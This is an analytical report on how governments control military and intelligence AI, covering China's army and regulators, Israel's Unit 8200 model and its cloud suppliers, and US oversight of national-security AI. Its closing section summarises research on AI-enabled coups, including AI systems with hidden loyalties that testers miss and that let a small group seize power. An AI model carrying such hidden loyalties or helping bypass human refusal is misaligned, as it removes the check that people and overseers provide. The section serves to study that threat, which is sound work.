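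A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of the army's requests for proposals from the same two years. The army wanted AI for nearly every kind of military work, including tools to help commanders make decisions. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, many of the requests set short deadlines, which let the army try out ideas quickly and cheaply. An army that buys many small systems from many suppliers should find each of them easier to replace than the Pentagon would find Palantir, but outsiders cannot tell whether this is also true of the secret systems.

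### The army's use of DeepSeek

The notices end in December 2024, a month before the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding about a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a large state-owned arms maker, had also presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to carry out support tasks by itself. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed. Army hospitals have used DeepSeek's model for tasks such as suggesting treatments.

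The army has used American models too. In 2024 Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described an intelligence tool they had built from Meta's Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Llama's weights were free to download, so the company had no practical way to prevent it.

DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish model weights, so the army's use of their models is weak evidence that the firms are working for it. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped Chinese military and intelligence operations, but did not publish the evidence. Either way, a Chinese commander with a copy of an open model does not face the restrictions that caused the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A firm could keep its next model closed, but it would then have to refuse the army access more directly.

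### Registration, Party branches and state money

The CAC built its registration and testing system mainly to control political content and stop chatbots from getting around China's existing censorship. In the past two years the CAC and the bodies under it have also begun to address cyber-attacks, psychological harm and the loss of human control over AI. New rules require AI developers to set up ethics committees, and officials organise expert reviews of models that could influence public opinion, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026).

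The CAC can also investigate firms. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that the CAC was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

The Party also has members inside the firms. Its constitution calls for a branch in any organisation with at least three Party members, and large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have Party committees. The Party can use these committees to learn about a company's plans and express its wishes. It is much harder to show that the committees decide which models a company trains.

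Small state shareholdings give officials a more formal say. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. ByteDance has since become one of China's leading AI developers. A 1% stake earns the state very little, so the state probably bought it for the board seat.

State funding is much larger. Economists cited by Enikos.gr estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In March 2025 the NDRC announced a 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) investment fund, The Wire China reported. The fund lets the NDRC reward firms as well as restrict them. But several state bodies finance AI firms, which may weaken each one's influence, because a firm that dislikes one city's conditions can seek money from another.

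### Travel limits

In 2026 the government began requiring some leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carries a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says officials choose people for their importance to the country and not just their seniority. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but applying such rules to private companies is unusual. By late September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg sources cited by InternetUA.

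Beijing, like Groves at Los Alamos, cannot easily replace the specialists it depends on. Limits on leaving the country can keep researchers in China without ensuring that they work well. The limits may also encourage ambitious engineers to go abroad early, before they become important enough for the government to keep.

### How Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025 after an American venture capital firm led a $75 million investment in it. People familiar with the move said the company had not asked Chinese regulators for approval, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

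The Commerce Ministry announced an investigation into Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026. In March officials called Manus's two co-founders to Beijing for talks, then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the NDRC ordered the parties to undo the sale. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* says the notice was one sentence long and relied on a national security review that Beijing had never publicly used before. The authorities argued they had jurisdiction because Manus's original Beijing company still existed, according to Mint's *China Bans Meta’s Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds*.

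When China ordered the deal reversed, Meta had already added Manus's technology to some of its products. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person briefed on the order, who told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to reverse and that the order was mainly a warning to others and a bargaining chip before Xi's summit with Trump. But in August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again to comply with regulators, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The travel ban on the founders probably helped Beijing enforce the order, because it gave Beijing leverage over a company whose offices were in Singapore.

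Several regulators examined the deal. The Commerce Ministry and the NDRC jointly lead the security review, and its office is at the NDRC, according to the International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal*. The handover from one to the other may therefore have been routine rather than a sign of rivalry. The result is good evidence that the state can pursue goals that its AI founders and their foreign investors oppose.

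### Export controls on models

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a large model abroad if the model met any of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
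- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or usage.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold. The largest had used about a fifth of the computing power it requires, partly because Chinese firms have fewer advanced chips. Four models had passed the second threshold. The third is so vague that officials could apply it to almost any successful model, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

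The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use the models through online services. That access might be enough for someone planning a cyber-attack, so the draft export curbs seem better designed to protect Chinese technology than to prevent misuse.

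The draft would also exempt technology that is already public, which gives firms a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. Exports of open-source AI could get automatic licences. In the meantime, firms had to register their exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that six days after the proposal, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their plans to release models openly and license them abroad. The ministries had asserted control over open releases without stopping them.

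### The Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security has several advantages over the civilian ministries. A 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their software to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the industry ministry shared these reports with the security ministry. If AI models find many more flaws, the security ministry could learn of them before most users have a fix. American companies have no such general duty to their government.

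Unlike most secret agencies, the security ministry appeals directly to the public. In 2023 it opened an account on WeChat, China's main social media app, where it warns people about foreign spies. But media control in China is tight, so the ministry could hardly do this against the leaders' wishes.

The Party has punished its security officials severely. Ma Jian, a vice-minister of state security, received a life sentence for corruption in 2018. Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the security services from the Politburo Standing Committee, received the same sentence in 2015 for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. Xi later made Chen Yixin, who had worked under him in Zhejiang province, minister of state security. Like Beria's fall, these cases suggest that security chiefs cannot keep power once the other leaders turn against them. They do not show how much the ministry did on its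 own before then, and Zhou's accusers had reasons to exaggerate.

The ministry looks more like the Party's instrument than an independent power, but outsiders would struggle to tell the difference in AI policy. They can see the law, the ministry's public warnings and the occasional arrest, but not what it tells Xi about foreign AI, which firms it approaches or what it keeps from the CAC. A public reversal would be better evidence, for example if the leadership took the vulnerability reports away from the ministry, or if the ministry kept them against the leadership's orders.

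The Party's leaders have legal authority over every public body in China's AI programmes and, through the ministries, strong powers over the firms. Funding comes from many sources, including local governments with their own aims. The firms know the leading models best and employ most of the people who can build them, though the state can now keep some of those people in the country. Open weights give the army and the security agencies access that no Chinese firm can withdraw. Beijing has stopped a sale, restricted travel and made firms register their models, but it still depends on private developers to build new models.

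## Israel's Unit 8200 and its cloud suppliers

Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, has reportedly trained its own language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. That goes further than running an existing model, as the Chinese army can do by downloading one from DeepSeek without the firm's permission. But Unit 8200 also stored Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's cloud, and in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services involved.

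### The unit's place in the army

Unit 8200 does roughly the same work as the NSA. It belongs to the army's Military Intelligence Directorate, whose head answers to the chief of the general staff. The chief of staff answers to the defence minister and the cabinet. The Defence Ministry buys equipment and runs research for the army.

In January 2025 the defence ministry's research directorate set up an AI administration with the army to centralise work on AI and autonomous systems across the armed forces (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration*, 2025). This could give the ministry some influence over Unit 8200's models, but the administration seems more concerned with battlefield machines. Its head, Yaron Sarig, spoke of drone swarms and ground robots in *This is the First Robotics War* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2025).

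Eyal Zamir started the administration while he was the ministry's director general. Later, as chief of staff, he planned a separate army branch for unmanned systems and AI, due to open by early December 2026, according to Calcalist. It is not clear that either body has any authority over Unit 8200's language model.

### A model trained on intercepted calls

In March 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published a joint investigation of the model. +972's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* explains that existing models handled the formal Arabic of newspapers and books but not the dialects people speak. Few transcripts of ordinary conversation exist online, but the unit had intercepted millions of conversations. A call in which someone asks a friend to come outside has no intelligence value,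 but it helps a model learn how people talk. The unit also used Lebanese dialects, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Some of the investigation's claims have named sources, while others depend on people whom the reporters did not name.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The army was building a large model from its Arabic intelligence data | Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who called himself the project's leader in a public lecture in 2024; three unnamed security sources |
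| The training data included 100 billion words of Arabic | One unnamed source |
| Reservists from technology firms helped | Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli firm AI21 Labs, for his own employees; unnamed sources for other firms |
| The model would answer questions about particular people | Unnamed sources |
| Smaller models already help to choose people for arrest | Unnamed sources |

The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether the army had started using it. If the figure of 100 billion words is right, the collection is huge for spoken Arabic but small for a frontier model. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The unit may have started with an existing open model and trained it further, which would have needed much less data and computing power.

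The smaller models already transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search them for suspicious words, so army commanders in the West Bank can read raw intelligence without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's translators. One source said a commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month. If so, the models have moved some decisions from the unit's analysts to field officers, who may know less about how the software makes mistakes.

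Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit was using the private conversations of people suspected of no crime to build a tool that might later be used to cast suspicion on them. The army did not answer the reporters' detailed questions, but said that professionals rigorously supervised any use of technology to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. This statement did not address Campbell's objection to the training data. Some intelligence sources were less worried about accuracy than about how many arrests the models made possible.

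### Experts on reserve duty

The army set up a team to work on generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an offline network, but the army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft.

The unit's own project made little progress until October 2023, when Israel called up its reserves for the war in Gaza. The reservists included language-model specialists from private firms. Google said its employees' reserve duty had nothing to do with the company, while Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

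Israel could call up its specialists without their employers' agreement, whereas Groves had to drop his plan to make the Los Alamos physicists Army officers. The call-up gave the unit experts of the kind governments usually struggle to hire. However, reservists eventually go back to their jobs, so the unit may need another call-up, or better pay, to build the next model. It seems to have accepted weaker general capability in return for a model that handled the dialects and that no supplier could withdraw.

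### Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 used to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Yossi Sariel, who took command in early 2021, wanted to keep the calls of millions of people, so that officers could listen to the earlier calls of anyone who later attracted their attention. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reports that he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, late that year and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft says Nadella joined only the last ten minutes of the meeting and did not discuss what the data contained. The system began operating in 2022 and typically kept calls for about a month.

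The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft files and 11 unnamed sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. The files describe daily contact between the two sides' engineers and a plan to move up to 70% of the unit's data to Azure, including top secret material. The claims about how the unit used the calls depend on the unnamed sources. Three people from the unit said the system had helped officers prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it provided excuses for arrests, and several insisted that it had prevented attacks on Israelis.

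By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026) treats all of this as recordings of Palestinians, but the Guardian was more careful, because some of the data may belong to other army units. As a rough check, the rate in the unit's slogan, "a million calls an hour", would produce 720 million calls in 30 days. Those calls would have to average nearly 17 minutes to fill 200 million hours. Since most calls are much shorter, the total probably includes other data or calls that the unit kept for longer than a month.

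The army first said that the law governed its agreements with civilian companies. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, but Microsoft's records soon contradicted that denial.

### Why Microsoft withdrew some services

Microsoft's terms forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review it commissioned had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. In August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new claims (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the Defence Ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's cloud and AI subscriptions.

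The investigators read Microsoft's own accounts, emails and messages but did not open the stored data, because the company promises customers privacy. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not look up without breaking that promise. Microsoft could switch off the service because it ran the machines, but it learned that it might have a reason to do so only after a newspaper reported leaks. Secrecy usually prevents outside complaints of this kind.

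Microsoft's headquarters may also have known less than its Israeli office. Some of the engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200, and one source said it was obvious to the Israeli office what the unit would store. Alon Haimovich, the office's head, left in May 2026 after an internal review of the office's work with the defence establishment, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, citing the Israeli business daily Globes. Tech Times says Microsoft ousted him, but the company had announced only that he would step down. The Guardian reported that investigators asked whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

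Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, does not mention the departures. The company promises stricter reviews before it signs national security deals and a closer look at how employees handle foreign security clearances. Better training alone would not solve the problem, because an employee with a clearance may have a legal duty to keep secrets from the company's managers.

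Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI, including translation, to the Defence Ministry. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that the "vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the army remained in place.

The withdrawal also came too late to deprive the unit of its recordings, which it had apparently moved out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Unnamed sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army replied to the Guardian, and Microsoft's final report cites only press accounts of where the data was going. By May 2026 the Defence Ministry had moved some of its other cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to JNS.

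### Project Nimbus

Microsoft sold to the Defence Ministry on its standard terms. Google and Amazon work under Project Nimbus, a government cloud contract with an initial term of seven years that also covers the security services and military units. Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, a reprint of a +972 Magazine investigation, describes two unusual conditions found in leaked Finance Ministry documents.

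Israel's Nimbus cloud contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. According to The Jerusalem Post, they cannot suspend its access either. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause stops a supplier from setting limits beyond the law, whereas Nimbus reportedly lets the suppliers keep such limits in their terms of service but not enforce them against Israel.

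The second condition requires the firms to warn Israel if a foreign court makes them hand over its data. Because the court may forbid them to tell anyone, they send the warning as a coded payment within 24 hours of handing over the data. The Wire explains that the sum, in shekels, is the foreign country's dialling code followed by enough zeros to make four digits. An American order would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels and an Italian one 3,900. If the firms cannot legally signal even the country, they pay 100,000 shekels. The warning comes too late to prevent the disclosure, but Israel could protest or move the rest of its data.

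Google, by contrast, told The Intercept (2024) that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service. It has also said the work is not aimed at classified or intelligence uses, although Israel's Finance Ministry announced in 2021 that the contract would serve the defence establishment. Two large Israeli arms makers, Rafael and IAI, have to use the Nimbus clouds, according to an Intercept report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google's statement about its terms and the leaked documents could both be accurate if customers promise to obey rules that Google has no right to enforce.

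Officials drafting the Nimbus contract foresaw lawsuits against the firms over Israel's use of their technology in the occupied territories, according to the copy of the investigation published by Jews for Justice for Palestinians, a campaign group. They therefore negotiated protection against the kind of interruption that Unit 8200 later faced at Microsoft. If the unit has moved its recordings to Amazon under Nimbus, the protection the ministry negotiated now covers it, but nobody outside has confirmed the move.

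### Dependence on the cloud

Unit 8200 can keep running its own model on an offline network whatever OpenAI decides, but a cloud company can switch off the storage and computing it provides. According to unnamed intelligence sources, the unit's leaders turned to Microsoft because they concluded the army's servers were too small.

Storage alone does not seem to explain the unit's use of Microsoft's cloud. A commercial hard drive can hold 20 terabytes, so all 11,500 terabytes would fit on 575 drives, or 1,725 for three copies, which Israel could easily afford. One source said using Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have, and others in the unit disliked keeping secrets abroad. Processing millions of calls a day is harder than storing them, because it takes powerful computers, electricity and staff to run them. The unit also hoped to increase its work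 on Azure tenfold. Its dependence on Microsoft was therefore partly Sariel's choice, because he wanted to expand quickly and had won a large budget for the cloud.

Changing clouds may have been easier for the unit than for most customers. If it kept calls for only a month, it could lose every old recording and still have a full archive on a new cloud within a month. But it would have to rebuild Microsoft's custom security features, and moving from Microsoft to Amazon would still leave it dependent on American suppliers.

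### Israeli review of the unit's work

In the investigations, the only Israeli objections from outside the army came from the Justice and Finance ministries. They concerned the risk of Israel losing its data or its suppliers, not whether Unit 8200 should record a whole population. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that both ministries worried about lawsuits forcing cloud companies to surrender data stored abroad. In a 2022 opinion, the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might also lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

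The unit's commander went ahead with the project despite warnings from two ministries. This is weak evidence of bureaucratic autonomy, because neither ministry commands the unit and no report suggests that the defence minister opposed the project.

Other Israeli bodies have the power to investigate such a project. A subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees the intelligence services in closed sessions. The State Comptroller audits the army and the Defence Ministry, and the Supreme Court hears petitions against the army, including from Palestinians. The newspaper investigations do not cover what any of these bodies did about the model or the recordings. The subcommittee or the comptroller could have examined either in secret, but a petitioner would have had to know that the system existed.

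A foreign regulator may also get involved. Tech Times reports a formal complaint to Ireland's data regulator, because Microsoft kept some of the data in Ireland. The regulator has power over Microsoft under European law, but would have much less influence over the Israeli army, particularly once the data had left Europe.

Sariel resigned in 2024, accepting responsibility for the unit's part in failing to prevent the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The surveillance was not the reason he left, and the cloud project continued without him.

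The Israeli government has legal authority over Unit 8200 and can call up the experts it needs. The unit has the intercepted data, its own model and the best knowledge of how officers use both. Microsoft had a financial reason to keep the relationship, since it expected hundreds of millions of dollars from the unit over five years, but the work also brought pressure from employees, investors and the press. Microsoft controlled access to its cloud and restricted the unit's access once, after the unit had apparently moved the recordings. If the leaked terms of Nimbus are accurate, Google and Amazon have promised not to impose such restrictions.

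## What happens to oversight and accountability

To check a secret programme, an outsider needs to know what it is doing and have some way to stop it. Journalists and whistleblowers may know about an abuse but can only publicise it. Auditors have the same difficulty, as the GAO found when it criticised the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA. Inspectors general, who investigate a department from within and also report to Congress, can read secret files but can only make recommendations. Congress can withhold money and judges can forbid an action, but somebody has to bring them the facts first. Microsoft, likewise, restricted Unit 8200's use of its cloud only after journalists reported what the company's earlier review had missed.

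### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI will make national security agencies even harder to hold accountable. Secrecy already hides an agency's decisions from Congress and the courts. If the agency also relies on a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, its own officials will not fully understand those decisions either.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) describes how secrecy and the opacity of AI would hamper each overseer. Government lawyers would struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor had trained it. Legislators might not know why a weapon failed, how much it did by itself, or whether an important intelligence report came from an AI tool, so they might not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks does not assume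 that officials act in bad faith. In an earlier Just Security essay, *The Double Black Box*, she points out that secrecy also encourages sloppy work and groupthink.

Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, asked at a panel on Professor Deeks's *The Double Black Box* whether an accurate AI system differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use (Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*). A model is in one respect easier to check than a person, because an inspector can run it on thousands of old cases and count the mistakes. But the inspector would need access to the model, enough cases with known answers, and the skill to design the test.

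Deeks mainly proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled partly on the rules for covert action. Agencies would have to report to Congress on their use of such systems and notify it of certain decisions. She would also ban AI from nuclear command and control, create a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and set up an expert board with access to secrets. Within the executive branch, several agencies would jointly review risky tools before use.

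Patel supports more reporting but doubts that existing reporting models suit AI. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can describe to Congress, whereas an AI system in a command post may run all day. Maven helped American forces hit about 340 targets a day during the war with Iran, and a notice about each one would overwhelm the committees. Congress would have to choose what triggers a report, such as a new use for a model or a serious error. Its members would also need staff who could understand the reports.

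Deeks argued in an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates*, that technology companies, American states and foreign allies could provide some of the checks that Congress and the courts do not, because the government needs their help with secret operations and they learn about them as a result. But in September 2025 she told the panel that she had become more pessimistic about the companies, which seemed to have lost interest in ethics. Anthropic's refusal a few months later suggests that her original idea was partly right, since the public learned of the Pentagon's terms because the company objected to them. A company may also complain about a rival. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 apparently because another company had warned the department of a loophole in the model's safeguards, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).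 Such warnings can be useful, but a competitor has a reason to exaggerate.

### May an agency use a frontier model on Americans' data?

An American intelligence agency is probably allowed to use a frontier model to analyse bulk data on Americans, as long as it obtained the data lawfully and its own lawyers approve.

| Step | Main rules | Who would know | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept foreigners' messages, including those to and from Americans | Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as it stood in 2025 | The agency, the surveillance court, the intelligence committees | The court, when it reviews the programme's ground rules |
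| Buy data from a broker | The Constitution, privacy law and the agency's own policy | The agency and the broker | The agency's lawyers and leaders, or the broker |
| Obtain a model | Procurement law, the contract and a June 2026 presidential memorandum | The agency and the supplier | The supplier, before it signs |
| Run the model on the data | The June memorandum and agency policy | Analysts, their managers and lawyers | The same people |
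| Act on the result | Depends on the action; a prosecution has to satisfy a court | Perhaps the person affected | A judge, if a case reaches court |

Section 702 let agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Patel reports that in 2024 they targeted nearly 300,000 people, some of whom were in contact with Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the general rules but not each target. Deeks expects the court to ask about a model's training data and error rates when an agency wants to watch a particular person. Patel is not sure it would, and suggests that Congress require agencies to disclose this information. The court could also use its periodic reviews of Section 702 to regulate AI.

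Government agencies do not need a court's approval to buy data from brokers. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA's director acknowledged that the agency bought records of internet traffic, including traffic entirely within the United States. The records did not include the content of messages.

A capable model makes such data much more revealing. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to compile a profile of one person's purchases, movements and contacts (the numbers are invented). Profiling a million people would take four million hours, or a year's work for 2,000 analysts. No agency could have done this quietly, even if its lawyers considered it legal. If a model can do the work in a few days, the law has to provide the limit that the shortage of analysts used to provide. Amodei made a similar argument to the Pentagon.

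Until June 2026, agencies had to follow President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. The framework published with it prohibited some uses of AI and required extra precautions for uses with a high impact on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to list their high-impact systems every year, and officials overseeing AI had to write annual reports, with unclassified public versions where practicable.

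President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for obeying this rule, and private parties cannot sue to enforce the new memorandum. A classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems were due by 3 September. Trump wanted the policy to follow the rules for ordinary government AI as far as appropriate, so it could bring back some of the lost procedures.

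Experts disagree about how much changed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because Biden also made commanders responsible for how they used AI (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The privacy group EPIC objects that agencies no longer have concrete steps to follow. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy of American "citizens", since constitutional protections cover noncitizens in the United States too. Both seem right, because the same people are accountable as before but inspectors have fewer required records for checking their work. Biden's rules also had a weakness, since any later president could cancel them.

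The June memorandum also makes it riskier for a supplier to refuse. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. One of these policies is that no company may be able to disable a system the government depends on. A clause that forbids surveillance may not count as a way to disable a system, but a cautious firm might not want to take the risk. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

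Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides where lawful surveillance ends. He wants Congress to set the limit in law.

### Letters to the White House and a lawsuit

By the end of 2026, congressional oversight had consisted mostly of letters. Budd, a Republican, sent copies of his June letter about CAISI's silence to the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA. But he set no deadline and threatened no consequences, and CAISI stayed silent. Senator Warren's July letter about the Pentagon's contracts had no more legal force than Budd's. By August, lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach as the White House worked out secret safety measures with the companies (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

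On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the new scheme for testing models before release, the names of participating companies and the scheme's legal basis. It sued four departments and White House offices on 1 September. Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, quotes the group's description of the scheme as a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products. This overstates the government's control, because firms can decline to take part in the scheme, although the government had already shown with Fable 5 that it could take a model off the market.

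The group narrowed its request in September and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October the government listed 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of the list, describes three kinds of record:

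- the seven-page scheme itself, dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority for the scheme;
- 28 messages to AI firms, 46 pages in all, about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

The messages suggest that officials were approving individual customers for early access, a larger role than "voluntary" implies. The record on legal authority is only a draft, written nine days before Trump signed the final order.

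The government has a good argument for withholding the 28 messages, because it says the names come from firms' confidential customer lists. Its reasons for keeping the whole scheme secret are harder to assess. The seven pages could include thresholds or methods that would help a hostile government, but they probably also include ordinary rules about who submits a model and when. A judge can read the pages in private and order the government to release part of them. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by early November.

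### Inspectors and weapons testers

The Pentagon has an office that tests new weapons independently of the services that want to buy them. Congress created it in 1983, and its director reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number, and to stop using contractors. He said the office duplicated other testing and the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some of that duplication is deliberate, because a service that has spent years on a weapon has an incentive to make its tests easy. Feinberg promised rigorous testing when he made Maven a permanent programme, but the office will find it harder to check that testing with half its staff.

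In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later held that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them. Their offices continued to work, though the dismissals may make their replacements more careful about offending the president. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that January, leaving it without the quorum it needed to start new investigations. Deeks would model her expert board on this one.

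Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing for oversight offices and let them report directly to its committees. This would make the offices harder to weaken quietly, but a president could still appoint people who ask few questions.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. They will have at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026)) and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents. Their committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and testimony. Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, has already issued 12 notices telling recipients to preserve records (Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*). The notices cover subjects such as the Trump family's business interests and alleged misconduct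 at the Department of Homeland Security, so the committee will have less time for AI.

The administration can resist a subpoena, and a court fight may take years. Congress may learn more quickly from the AI companies, which cannot claim the president's privileges and have copies of their contracts and correspondence. Secret material would still be hard to get this way, but a firm could explain which terms it had objected to.

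Changing the law will be harder than investigating. Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. They could attach conditions to the annual defence bill or to agency budgets, which he would find more awkward to reject. Budd's letter suggests that some Republicans might support a modest requirement, such as making CAISI publish its unclassified results.

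### Fewer people to refuse

Outside overseers often rely on insiders who object. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. Leaders have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and soldiers or officials who find an order outrageous can refuse, delay or leak it. If AI systems could do the work of these people, a small group could seize power without their cooperation. The paper warns in particular about systems loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties that testers fail to detect, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful models.

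In the Army's exercises with Maven, about 20 people did work that had once needed more than 2,000. If each person who saw a serious abuse had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of disclosing it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disclosure would be about 86% with 2,000 people and about 2% with 20.

The real difference is probably smaller, because most of the 2,000 would have seen only a fragment of the operation, while each of the 20 sees much more. People in a group also influence each other, so their decisions are not independent. Palantir says the 20 remain in charge of the targets. If so, the exercises are evidence that the human check has shrunk, not that it has disappeared.

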